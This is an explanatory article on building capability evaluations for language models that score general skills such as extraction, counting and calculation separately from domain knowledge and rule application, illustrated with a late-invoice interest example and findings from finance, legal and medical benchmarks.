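# Building capability evaluations that separate general skills from domain knowledge in professional tasks

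## What are general skills and domain knowledge in a professional task?

A professional task, such as working out the interest on a late invoice or a patient's risk score, requires both general skills and domain knowledge. General skills are useful in many fields, and the most important ones here are finding a value in a document, counting and calculating. Domain knowledge consists of the facts, rules, formulas and conventions of one field. A large language model may be strong in one and weak in the other, but most capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, report a single score that mixes the two.

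### Items, accuracy and equal scores

The basic unit of an evaluation is the item, which consists of one question put to a model, its correct answer and a scoring rule. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items. Scoring rules vary. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,047 calculations from patient notes, requires an exact match for point scores and dates but accepts a laboratory value within 5% of the correct one. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a set of paired science problems, accepts numerical answers within 2%.

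Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, points out that evaluators sometimes use accuracy to measure how well a model does on the benchmark itself, and sometimes to estimate how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because the benchmark's items are only a sample of that population.

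An average can also hide large differences between parts of a benchmark. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, ran GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Its average accuracy was about 0.89, but it scored only about 0.48 on classifying errors in translated sentences. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the usual practice to publishing an exam average without the evidence on individual questions.

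Two models can therefore reach the same accuracy for different reasons. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FinQA, a benchmark of numerical questions about financial reports. GPT-4o, a general model, and FinMA, a model built for finance, had similar overall scores. GPT-4o tended to do better at calculations, such as finding the net change in cash, while FinMA was better at questions that depend on a financial concept, such as identifying total equity. If that is right, a calculator would help FinMA more, and a reference text on accounting terms would help GPT-4o more. The medical calculations show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B had error rates of 76% and 78%, but missing medical knowledge accounted for half of GPT-3.5's errors and 71% of Mixtral-8x7B's.

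A single wrong answer is ambiguous in the same way. Abdaljalil and colleagues note that a model that fails a chemistry problem may not have known the formula, or may have known it and made a mistake in the steps. These comparisons show how a total score can mislead, but they don't show how current models would score, because most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

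### The parts of a task

Extraction means finding the right value or passage in a supplied document. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tests this skill on depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony that American lawyers take before a trial. One question asks for the exact text of a given line on a numbered page. The task is part of daily legal work but requires no legal knowledge, and the benchmark was designed so that even a non-expert should score at or near 100%. GPT-4o got 13% of such questions wrong on pages of only 15 lines.

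Counting means finding how many objects, events or units of time there are. A simple BIG-Bench Hard item lists a fish, a bear and a frog and asks for the number of animals. Calculation is arithmetic on known values. In Khandekar and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 went wrong only in the calculation when asked for a patient's LDL cholesterol. It had the correct formula (total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol minus one fifth of the triglycerides) and the values 215, 10 and 385, but it answered 142 instead of 128.

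In testing, domain knowledge means the facts, rules, formulas and conventions of a field that the question does not supply. What counts as domain knowledge therefore depends on the question as well as the field. If a question gives the formula for calculating cholesterol, it no longer tests whether the model knows that formula.

Rule application means deciding which rule fits the facts and carrying it out, whether the rule comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. Lawyers have long separated this step from knowing the rule, and *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for language models, does the same. In its example, the question is where BusinessMart, a company with activities in several places, has its principal place of business. Rule recall means identifying the court decision that governs the question, a case involving the car rental company Hertz. Rule application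 means picking out the facts that matter under that decision and concluding from them that the answer is California.

Hearsay, another legal example, is roughly defined in the US Federal Rules of Evidence as an out-of-court statement that a party introduces to prove that the statement is true. A model may recite this definition and still misjudge whether a particular email is hearsay. *FramingQA* (2026), which uses hearsay questions from *LegalBench*, deliberately leaves out the rule's many exceptions, so a good score shows that a model can apply the core definition, which is much less than a trial lawyer has to do.

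The table gives an example of each part in medicine, law and finance.

| Part | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Find the total cholesterol in a patient note | Find the text on line 7 of a deposition page | Find the due date on an invoice |
| Counting | Count the boxes a doctor has ticked on a checklist | Count the days left before a filing deadline | Count the days by which a payment is late |
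| Calculation | Subtract HDL and a fifth of the triglycerides from total cholesterol | Add up the sums in a damages claim | Multiply a debt by a rate and a fraction of a year |
| Domain knowledge | Know the formula for LDL cholesterol | Know the definition of hearsay | Know that euro money markets use a 360-day year |
| Rule application | Decide how many points a 70-year-old gets for age in a heart risk score | Decide whether a particular email is hearsay | Decide which method of counting days governs a contract, and use it |

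Rule application is hard to classify as either a general skill or domain knowledge. People in every field follow written rules, but choosing between rules often takes training in a particular field, so it is safer to report rule application separately.

### A worked example: interest on a late invoice

A supplier sends a customer an invoice for 12,000 euros, due on 1 March 2026. The customer pays on 15 April 2026. The contract sets interest on late payments at 8% a year. How much interest does the customer owe?

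The general formula is:

interest = amount × annual rate × (days late ÷ days in the year)

Extraction means finding four values: 12,000 euros, 8%, 1 March and 15 April. They may well be in different documents, with the rate in the contract, the amount and due date on the invoice, and the payment date on a bank statement. Counting means finding the number of days between the two dates, which is 31 days from 1 March to 1 April plus 14 more to 15 April, or 45 in total. (Someone who counts both the first and the last day gets 46.) The calculation multiplies a full year's interest, 12,000 × 0.08 = 960 euros, by the fraction of a year for which the payment was late.

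That fraction is where knowledge of finance comes in. Lenders and traders use several day-count conventions, which are rules for turning a period between two dates into a fraction of a year. Some of them go back to the time before computers, when a year of twelve 30-day months made the arithmetic easier by hand. Three common ones give three different answers here:

| Convention | Days late | Days in the year | Interest |
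|---|---|---|---|
| Actual days over a 365-day year | 45 | 365 | 118.36 euros |
| Actual days over a 360-day year | 45 | 360 | 120.00 euros |
| 30-day months over a 360-day year | 44 | 360 | 117.33 euros |

None of the three contains an error in extraction or arithmetic. Domain knowledge means knowing that such conventions exist, how each one treats months and years, and where each is customary. For example, euro money markets use actual days over 360, and US corporate bonds generally use 30-day months. Deciding which convention governs this contract is rule application. The last row of the table also shows that the parts are not fully independent. Under the 30-day convention, 1 March to 1 April is 30 days, so the total is 44. A model that counts calendar days perfectly will get the wrong number without knowing this convention.

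The question has no single correct answer as written, because the contract does not name a convention and no central authority prescribes one. The item's writer has to specify the convention, and how they do so changes what the item tests. The writer could tell the model to count actual days and divide by 360, which requires no knowledge of finance beyond the interest formula. Or the writer could state that interest accrues as it does on the euro money market, which also tests whether the model knows that market's convention. The correct answer is 120.00 euros in both versions.

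The scoring rule matters just as much, because the three answers lie within about 2.3% of one another. If the correct answer is 118.36 euros and the item uses the 2% margin from *IsoSci*, the other two answers would also count as correct, and the item could not detect a model that had chosen the wrong convention. With the 5% margin from the medical benchmark, even the miscount of 46 days, which gives 120.99 euros, would pass. An item meant to test knowledge of day-count conventions has to score the answer to the cent, or close to it.

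### Where the boundary blurs

Choosing the relevant value in a document may itself need expertise, even though extraction looks like the most general of the skills. Khandekar and colleagues describe two ways this happens in medicine. A patient note may use a synonym, so a model looking for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, has to recognise the name glycohemoglobin. Or the note may never name the condition. A risk score may depend on whether the patient has hypertension, but the note gives only a blood pressure of 160/100. A reader needs some medical knowledge to see that this reading indicates hypertension.

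In law, Blair-Stanek and colleagues contrast finding the line where a plaintiff says "I have therapy tomorrow" with finding a passage that proves the plaintiff receives psychological care. A text search can do the first. The same line may answer the second, but choosing it requires a judgement about what counts as proof. The invoice could raise the same problem. If it shows issue, delivery and due dates, choosing the one from which interest runs requires domain knowledge, and a wrong choice would look like an extraction failure.

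Existing benchmarks are hard to sort by whether they test general skills or domain knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) divides 24 benchmarks into knowledge-centred and reasoning-centred ones, but the labels describe only what each benchmark mainly requires, since many need both. Huber and Niklaus had two people and four language models label benchmark tasks with categories from education research. Agreement between the human and model labels averaged 0.63 for the type of thinking a task requires but only 0.31 for the type of knowledge, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

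One way around the problem is to rate each item on several scales instead of assigning it to a single category. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate every item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Among them are scales for locating information, judging which information is relevant, reasoning about quantities, applying rules, and knowledge of applied fields such as medicine and law. The blood pressure example could then score on both relevance and medical knowledge. Five human raters using these scales agreed fairly well, averaging 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. A simpler method is the skill map, or Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires. Both methods still require judgement, but they record it so that others can dispute it.

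### What separate scores are for

The first use is choosing a model. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) considers someone who wants to find which of many models has the most knowledge of a specialised field. Perplexity, a common general measure of how well a model predicts text, averages over all the words in a text, including those unrelated to the field. But a buyer may need general skills more than domain knowledge. If a company's contracts all state the day-count convention, the model doesn't need to have memorised the conventions, and it matters more that it reads dates and counts the days between them correctly.

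Separate scores also help in choosing a remedy. A model that miscalculates needs a calculator or a short program, while one that lacks a convention may need only a reference text in the prompt. Other weaknesses call for more training. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the older GPT-3.5-turbo on examples of their legal look-up tasks, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But the training has to match the weakness. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that skill in mathematical reasoning did not readily carry over to medicine, largely because the models lacked medical knowledge. On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy correlated more strongly with a model's knowledge than with the quality of its reasoning.

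A reference text may not be enough either. *Re-TASK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model that lacks a piece of knowledge and one that is given the knowledge but doesn't apply it properly. Their example is predicting a criminal sentence, where the model first has to assess how badly the victim was hurt. The official guidelines for grading injuries are the knowledge, while using them to grade a particular injury is a separate ability, which they propose to support by adding worked examples to the prompt. In the invoice case, a model might receive a page on day-count conventions and still default to dividing by 365.

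The remaining use is predicting performance on new tasks, which an average score does poorly. Zhou and colleagues observe that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, gives little idea of whether it will solve a particular problem. They instead compare a model's ability on each scale with what a task demands on the same scale, defining ability as the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. Comparing totals would suggest the opposite, since the model's abilities add up to 9 and the task's demands to only 5.

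Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the version of this study that appeared in *Nature*, reports that such predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. An error rate of about one in eight is tolerable when deciding where to try a model first, but much less so when deciding which of its answers to leave unchecked. Applied to the invoice, the method would predict that a model that counts reliably but doesn't know day-count conventions can work out how many days' notice a tenant has given, but will make mistakes with the accrued interest on a bond.

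## How is a professional task broken into testable parts?

Task analysis, a method from the study of work and training, splits a task into the operations people carry out to do it. In a capability evaluation, it produces a list of parts, each narrow enough for a single item to test. The late invoice example was easy to split because all its steps are visible. Most professional work needs a more careful procedure because experts do some of it without noticing.

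### From real examples to a list of parts

The procedure starts with real examples of the task, such as twenty late invoices with their contracts and the interest an accountant charged on each. Real files contain complications that someone inventing examples would leave out, such as a part payment or a change of rate. The evaluator also has to choose which tasks to collect. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew on O\*NET, a US classification of occupations, and on discussions with more than ten financial institutions to choose the tasks for *BizCompass*, a benchmark of 14,855 business questions.

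Practitioners then solve the examples and describe each step aloud. A written manual is a poor substitute because experienced people leave out steps that have become automatic. An accountant who has used the same day-count convention for years may never mention choosing it, so the interviewer must keep asking how they knew what to do next. Asking for written solutions is cheaper. For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), financial professionals wrote 537 questions in nine categories. Each question came with its source documents, answer and step-by-step solution, and a different expert checked the calculations and content.

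The evaluator uses these accounts to list every operation with its input and output, then labels each one. Most operations can be labeled by what a careful person from outside the field would need to produce the output from the input. If they would need nothing more, the operation is a general skill. If they would only need to look up a fact or formula, it is domain knowledge. If they would still have to judge how the rule fits the facts, it is rule application. The evaluator then merges duplicates, so that finding a due date and finding a payment date become one part.

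Finally, a second expert labels the same list without seeing the first expert's labels. The share of identical labels exaggerates their agreement, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts label 20 operations as general or domain-specific. Each calls 14 of them general, and they agree on 16, or 80%. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Disagreements often mean that a definition is vague or that one "operation" is really two.

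Some evaluators discard items that experts can't agree on. Hao and colleagues, for example, dropped any item that lacked unanimous consent after two rounds of discussion. This produces cleaner items but can remove borderline cases, such as a blood pressure reading that only a medically trained reader recognises as hypertension. It is better to calculate agreement before discarding anything.

The table below applies the procedure to the invoice, in the version where the contract says that interest accrues as it does on the euro money market.

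| Operation | Input | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the amount owed | Invoice | 12,000 euros | Extraction |
| Find the due date | Invoice | 1 March 2026 | Extraction |
| Find the payment date | Bank statement | 15 April 2026 | Extraction |
| Find the interest clause | Contract | 8% a year, as on the euro money market | Extraction |
| Recall the interest formula | A request for the interest owed | Amount × rate × fraction of a year | Domain knowledge |
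| Recall the market's convention | The name of the market | Actual days over a 360-day year | Domain knowledge |
| Fit the convention to the case | Convention and two dates | Calendar days from 1 March to 15 April, divided by 360 | Rule application |
| Count the days | Two dates | 45 | Counting |
| Calculate the interest | 12,000 euros, 8%, 45 and 360 | 120.00 euros | Calculation |

The four look-ups are the same operation with different targets, so the nine operations reduce to six parts. Each row is also a draft test item. The evaluator supplies the correct input and asks for the output, so a mistake in an earlier step can't affect the answer. The table can also be a first draft of a skill map, which statistical methods use to estimate separate skills from items that require several at once.

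### Working back from the claim

After listing the operations in a task, the tester still has to choose which ones to write test items for. Evidence-centred design, a framework that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed for educational tests in 2003, starts from the claim the tester wants to make about the test-taker. The tester then works out what evidence would support that claim, and only then writes items to produce it.

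For the invoice, the claim might be that a model can calculate late-payment interest when a contract names a day-count convention but doesn't explain it. The evidence would be answers correct to the cent on contracts that name various conventions. The model would also have to answer correctly on the same contracts with the convention explained, since otherwise a failure could come from the arithmetic.

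Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted this framework to language-model benchmarks. The designer first states which models the benchmark is for, who will use the results and how they should interpret them. The design then has five modules:

| Module | What the designer decides | A choice for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which abilities to measure, and why the intended use requires them | Knowledge of conventions, because the buyer's contracts only name them |
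| Content | Which items could reveal those abilities | Invoices with dates for which the conventions give different answers |
| Adaptation | What instructions, examples or training the models get | The same prompt for every model, with no calculator |
| Assembly | Which items from the pool to use, and how many | Equal numbers for each convention |
| Evidence | How to score each answer and combine the scores | Correct to the cent, with a separate score for each convention |

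In each module, the designer has to describe the choice, justify it and support that justification with evidence, such as a study of whether experts think the test items capture the ability. A worksheet of 20 questions guides the process.

Liu and colleagues used the worksheet to examine three well-known benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, treats abilities such as causal reasoning as parts of general language understanding without defining them or explaining the connection. HELM, a larger collection, reuses a set of yes-or-no questions to measure social bias, among other things, though the questions weren't designed for that. The benchmarks' creators often justified a scoring method only by saying that it was standard. These case studies relied on the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may miss things the creators considered but didn't document. They also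 don't show that designing a benchmark with the worksheet makes it better at measuring abilities.

### Decompositions in finance

*BizBench* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues, 2023) divides financial question answering into three groups of tasks. In quantity extraction, the model finds the number in a text or table that matches a description. In domain knowledge tasks, it answers multiple-choice questions about finance, or writes a formula as code from the formula's name and description. In the third group, which combines the other two, it writes a short Python program to answer a financial question, and a computer runs the program. Because the computer does the arithmetic, the benchmark barely tests the model's ability to calculate.

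Performance on the different parts does seem to vary separately. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues compared Llama 2 with CodeLlama, a version trained further on code. At the 7-billion-parameter size, this training raised average accuracy on the program-writing tasks by 16.4 percentage points but slightly lowered scores on extraction and multiple-choice questions, which a single total would have hidden.

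Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues' error analysis is more informative than the scores. GPT-4 failed 44 of the 121 test questions in FinCode, a set of program-writing questions in the style of professional exams. In a typical question, the model must calculate the net present value (today's value of future income, minus the cost) of a project that costs $500 and pays $500 in year five and again in year ten, at a discount rate of 10%. The researchers attributed 37 of the 44 errors to missing business or financial knowledge and none to extraction. Of the other seven, four came from ambiguous questions and one each from a wrong unit, miscounted months and the order of operations.

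The absence of extraction errors means little, because FinCode questions supply the numbers. On program-writing questions about company reports, extraction was the largest source of error for the weaker Llama models. The 37 knowledge errors are also ambiguous. GPT-4 scored 100% when it had to write out 50 named financial formulas, so in some FinCode questions it may have known the right formula but failed to see that the question called for it. Those would be failures of rule application, for which *BizBench* has no separate category. *Finance Fundamentals*, a later test from Kensho, the company behind *BizBench*, is similarly divided into domain knowledge, quantity extraction and quantitative reasoning.

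Evaluators should check what a benchmark's categories mean before treating them as skills. FinanceBench, a set of questions about US companies' public filings, has 150 questions in its public version, 50 of each of three types, according to *Bad Genius* (2026). The types are a poor guide to skills because they mainly describe where a question came from: figures in the financial statements, a stock of generic analysts' questions, or an annotator's reading of one filing. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes questions of the first type as requiring computation, but its example asks only for the packaging company Amcor's net accounts receivable (money that customers owe) at the end of its 2020 financial year, and FinanceBench labels that question as information extraction.

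*Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues, 2024) therefore re-sorted 141 of the questions by what a solver has to do. Its seven categories range from retrieving one value (53 questions) and comparing a few values (18) to calculating a complex measure (47) and calculating one and judging whether the result is healthy (9). On 41 held-out questions, GPT-3.5 with a search system that finds relevant passages in the filings answered 55% of those in the three easier categories and 16% of those in the four harder ones.

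These categories are ordered so that each includes skills from the ones before it, which means a low score on a later category doesn't identify the weak skill. When Nguyen and colleagues let the same model split a question into simpler ones and search repeatedly, its score on the harder questions rose from 16% to 79%, although they had taught it no finance. In at least one case, the original problem was finding the inputs rather than analyzing them. The original system reported that it couldn't find the figures for Verizon's quick ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its short-term debts, while the improved version found them and calculated 0.54.

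Labelling questions by topic is less useful for this purpose. Experts tagged each question in *XFinBench* (2025) with capabilities and an average of 1.3 finance terms. A term such as "net present value" identifies the subject but doesn't show whether the question is hard because of recalling the formula or using it. *BizFinBench* (2025) has ten task types in five groups, and its numerical group includes portfolio allocation problems, which mix calculation with knowledge of investment. Hao and colleagues tried to connect practical tasks to underlying knowledge by correlating scores across 23 models. Some risk and portfolio tasks correlated more strongly with statistics and operations management than with finance. Such correlations are only weak evidence that a task requires a certain kind of knowledge, because a stronger model tends to do better at everything.

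### Decompositions in law

*LegalBench* separates recalling a rule from applying it, and reaching the right conclusion from explaining it. For some items, a model only has to decide, for example, whether a statement is hearsay. For others, it must give an explanation, and human graders check whether the explanation is correct and contains actual analysis. A model that guesses well can do better on the first kind of item than on the second.

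*Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) uses sections of the US tax code to divide statutory reasoning, which means deciding whether a written law applies to the facts of a case, into four subtasks. The first is to find the phrases in the statute that act as blanks, such as "the taxpayer" or "the taxable year". The second is to identify which of those phrases refer to the same thing. The third is to work out how the subsections depend on one another, for example whether a taxpayer must meet two conditions or only one of them. The fourth is to fill in the blanks with the facts of a case and decide whether the rule holds. The model is given the statute, so none of these subtasks requires it to remember tax law. The label "rule application" can therefore cover several operations, most of which are careful reading.

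Wang and colleagues divide a task into subtasks, then identify the "capability items" each subtask depends on. In their sentencing example, the subtasks are grading the injuries and setting the length of the sentence. Each capability item pairs a piece of knowledge with a skill, such as recalling or applying it. Adding demonstrations of these items to the prompt improved results on 200 legal cases by 45% for Yi-1.5-9B and by 24.5% for Llama3-Chinese-8B. The gains suggest that the decomposition found real weaknesses in these small models, although worked examples often help a model even when they aren't based on a task analysis.

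### A grid of skills and domains

Each decomposition above covers only one field, so it can't show whether a model that counts badly in finance also counts badly elsewhere. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested five skills in each of four domains: mathematics, science (mainly physics), coding, and what they call non-reasoning tasks, such as writing or looking up information.

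| Skill | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Carrying out arithmetic or algebra | Find the second-largest prime factor of 49,766 |
| Enumeration | Listing every case that meets given conditions | List all the primes in a range |
| Simulation | Following a process step by step | Find the temperature of a cooling object after 30 minutes |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling a theorem, law or definition | Recall Bragg's law of X-ray diffraction and find an angle |
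| Diagnosis | Finding and correcting an error | Spot a false solution that squaring an equation introduced |

The grid has 20 cells, one of which is empty because calculation has no counterpart among the non-reasoning tasks. The others hold 50 to 200 items each. Bai and colleagues used three stages to find items that need only one skill. They first wrote seed questions for each cell, avoiding any that combined skills. They then used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to search large public collections for similar questions, and removed near-duplicates. Finally, people checked that each remaining item tested only its intended skill and that the set was varied and had sensible difficulty labels.

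Fact retrieval items come in a guided form, which names the theorem, and an unguided form, which doesn't. Comparing a model's results on the two forms can show whether it fails to apply a theorem or fails to recall it. To test diagnosis, Bai and colleagues introduced a small error, such as a dropped condition, into a correct solution and asked the model to find and correct it.

They used the grid to compare two ways of training a model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. The models were the 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family.

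Reinforcement learning produced more even skill profiles than supervised fine-tuning in both mathematics and physics. Supervised fine-tuning produced sharp peaks and dips. The 4-billion-parameter model's diagnosis score in mathematics roughly tripled, while its enumeration and simulation scores fell. The 14-billion-parameter model got worse at calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval. Bai and colleagues also took models trained only on mathematics and tested them on the non-reasoning tasks. Neither method helped much there, but reinforcement learning again left a more even profile.

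The training data mattered as well as the type of training. Fine-tuning on long, detailed solutions gave a more balanced profile than fine-tuning on short ones, which mostly favoured calculation. Each method changed about 98% of the 14-billion-parameter model's parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the difference. The results come from one family of fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the balance of skills in current frontier models.

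The screening was also imperfect. One fact retrieval item requires the model to recall the formula for a cylindrical capacitor and then compute a value, so a wrong answer could come from either step. One calculation item requires the radius of a proton's path in a magnetic field, which depends on a formula that the summary of the question doesn't mention. An item on day-count conventions would have the same flaw if it required the interest in euros, but not if it required only the number of days in the year under the convention.

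### How fine should the parts be?

A practical rule is to split a part only if scoring the pieces separately could change a decision. Recalling a convention and applying it should be scored separately because a reference text may fix errors in recall but not in application. Multiplying by the rate and dividing by 360 can share a score, since a calculator fixes errors in both. Splitting too far also produces questions that no practitioner would recognise as part of the job, and success on them may be weak evidence of ability on the whole task.

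Finer parts also require more items. The approximate 95% margin of error for an accuracy of p on n independent items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 80% accuracy, 50 items give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 200 items give about 5.5. With six parts, the invoice test would need 1,200 items for the smaller margin, and splitting each part in three would raise that to 3,600. Nguyen and colleagues' category for explaining the causes of a change has only two questions, so a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on it. They reported results for groups of categories instead, which is sensible when individual categories have too few items to score separately.

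### Letting a language model do the decomposition

Expert time is expensive, and a language model can list a task's parts in minutes. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities. The same model then wrote 8,529 problems, solved them and checked the solutions. The results showed differences that an average would hide. For example, o3-mini scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in geometry and probability but lower in linear algebra.

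The researchers inspected 180 problems from 12 of the capabilities by hand. The automatic check was right about 91.7% of the solutions. It accepted one wrong solution and rejected 14 correct ones. But many problems within a capability were too similar, and some referred to earlier problems that the tested model would not be given. The inspection covered only the problems and their answers, so it did not test whether the 78 capabilities are distinct or whether o4-mini had left any out.

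An omission is the more serious risk in professional work. A model without knowledge of day-count conventions would probably list the steps of the invoice task as finding the values, counting the days, dividing by 365 and multiplying. Even if every item written from that list had a correct answer, the test would not reveal the missing knowledge. Labelling carries a similar risk. In Huber and Niklaus's comparison, people and language models agreed much less about the type of knowledge a task requires than about the type of thinking.

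It is safer for practitioners to narrate their solutions first, for a model to draft the list of operations from the transcripts, and for an expert to correct the draft. Afkanpour and colleagues acknowledge the danger of having one model generate, verify and score the problems, and suggest using a panel of different models. A panel can catch one model's errors, but it will help less with steps that practitioners rarely write down, because all the models may have learned from the same incomplete accounts.

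## How can general skills be tested so that domain knowledge does not matter?

A model should not be able to fail a general-skill item because it lacks specialised knowledge, or pass it by remembering the answer. Evaluators use three main designs to prevent both, and each leaves a different problem unsolved.

| Design | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simple operations on real professional documents | The reader needs no expertise, but length and layout stay realistic | A model may have memorised public documents |
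| Questions with limited background | No item requires more than school knowledge | An item may still mix several skills |
| Invented or disguised content | Memory of the field can't supply the answer | The text may be harder to read |

### Simple operations on real documents

The legal look-up tests by Blair-Stanek and colleagues use three kinds of text: 33,176 lines of real deposition transcripts, the US Code (the official collection of federal statutes), and artificial sections laid out like a statute or contract. Depending on the question, the model has to give the location of a quotation, copy the text at a given location or, for statutes, find where a section defines a term. There are 11 kinds of question, with 100 questions of each kind at each of six lengths.

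A program writes the questions. It replaces the transcripts' original page and line numbers, in case a model was trained on them. Most of its rules ensure that each question has only one correct answer. It never generates a question about the location of a line that has fewer than four words or closely resembles another line. For statutes, it generates a question about the text of a subsection only if that subsection has no further subdivisions, since otherwise it would be unclear whether to copy those too. An invoice test needs similar rules, because "Find the date" has one correct answer only if the invoice contains one date.

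The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the 11 kinds of question. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Maximum length in tokens | GPT-4-turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 86.2 | 97.0 | 94.4 |
| 8,000 | 73.8 | 90.1 | 83.0 |
| 16,000 | 66.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| 32,000 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| 64,000 | 34.5 | not tested | 72.2 |
| 128,000 | 19.7 | not tested | 50.1 |

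The averages hide large differences between tasks. At the longest setting, GPT-4o found 88% of the definitions in the US Code but copied the right transcript line only 10% of the time.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also examined why longer transcripts were harder. GPT-4 located 91% of quotations in one-page transcripts and 84% in two-page ones. Either the page break or the extra lines could have caused the drop, so they tested single pages with 50 lines, the same number as two ordinary pages. GPT-4 scored 84.8% on these, which suggests that the extra lines were responsible.

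Real documents also let a model answer from memory. To detect this, the researchers changed one detail in a section of the US Code, such as a number, and asked for the changed text. In 1,000 questions, GPT-4-turbo gave the old wording 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. These errors are rare but serious, because a lawyer who pastes in a newly amended statute needs the new version.

Fine-tuning brought GPT-3.5-turbo close to 100% on these look-up questions. It also raised the model's accuracy from 54.3% to 60.9% on SARA, a set of questions about whether US tax provisions apply to given facts. That is 18 more correct answers out of 276, so chance may account for part of the gain.

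These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and the questions may be in their training data because they went online before that data ended. Newer tests would have to show whether document length still causes problems.

### Extraction and counting in long documents

Finding one fact in a long document has become easier for some models. In *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about complete novels, most models were less accurate on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was not. Combining many facts, often called aggregation, is harder. A typical task is to count how many of a company's contracts expire this quarter.

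*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses documents from a simulated world to compare finding an answer in one document with combining information from several. With 128,000 tokens of text, Qwen3-235B scored 92.3% when the answer was in one document and 75.5% when it had to combine several. Qwen3-Next-80B's score on combining documents fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 80.8% at 128,000 and 59.6% at 200,000.

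Training can also improve recall without improving aggregation. In *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026), selecting better long documents for training raised a model's recall of facts from a 128,000-token text by about 21 points but did not consistently improve aggregation. An evaluator should therefore score the two skills separately.

The number of matching records matters as well as the length of the text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered between 1 and 20 short records through unrelated passages and asked models to count them. They compared 12 pairs of open models, or modes of the same model, with up to 32 billion parameters. In each pair, one answered immediately and the other reasoned in writing first.

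When models answered immediately, their median accuracy on 1,000-token passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy still fell in longer passages. With five records, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B scored 96.7% at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 20,000.

Shan and colleagues traced the difference to how the models found the records. Without written reasoning, a model spread its attention over all the records at once and formed only a blurred representation of how many there were. With it, the model listed the records one by one, which kept the running count distinct. But each step can still fail. If a model fails at each of N records independently with probability γ, its chance of a correct count is about:

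accuracy = (1 − γ)^N

Even a small error rate per record can therefore ruin a large count:

| Failure rate per record | 5 records | 20 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

The formula is only a rough guide because errors may cluster, and a missed record can cancel out one that the model counted twice. It still shows why a counting test should vary the number of matches and the length of the document separately. If longer documents always contain more matches, evaluators can't tell from the scores whether the length or the number of matches caused a failure.

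Larger models still have trouble with this kind of task. OOLONG-synth requires a model to classify many entries in a long document and answer questions about the totals. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes it as a test that frontier models haven't yet saturated. In the paper's comparison, which includes GPT-5.4, performance began to fall at about 40,000 tokens when a single model read the whole document.

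Many models can write and run code, which changes what a counting test measures. The cleanest way to measure this effect would be to give a model the same documents with and without a Python interpreter. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) provides related evidence from 174 tasks in which a model combines records and then draws a conclusion. Models that read all the records scored between 27.6% and 43.1%, depending on the set-up. They did better when they received a summary total instead, even on the 94 tasks where the records fitted within the model's context limit.

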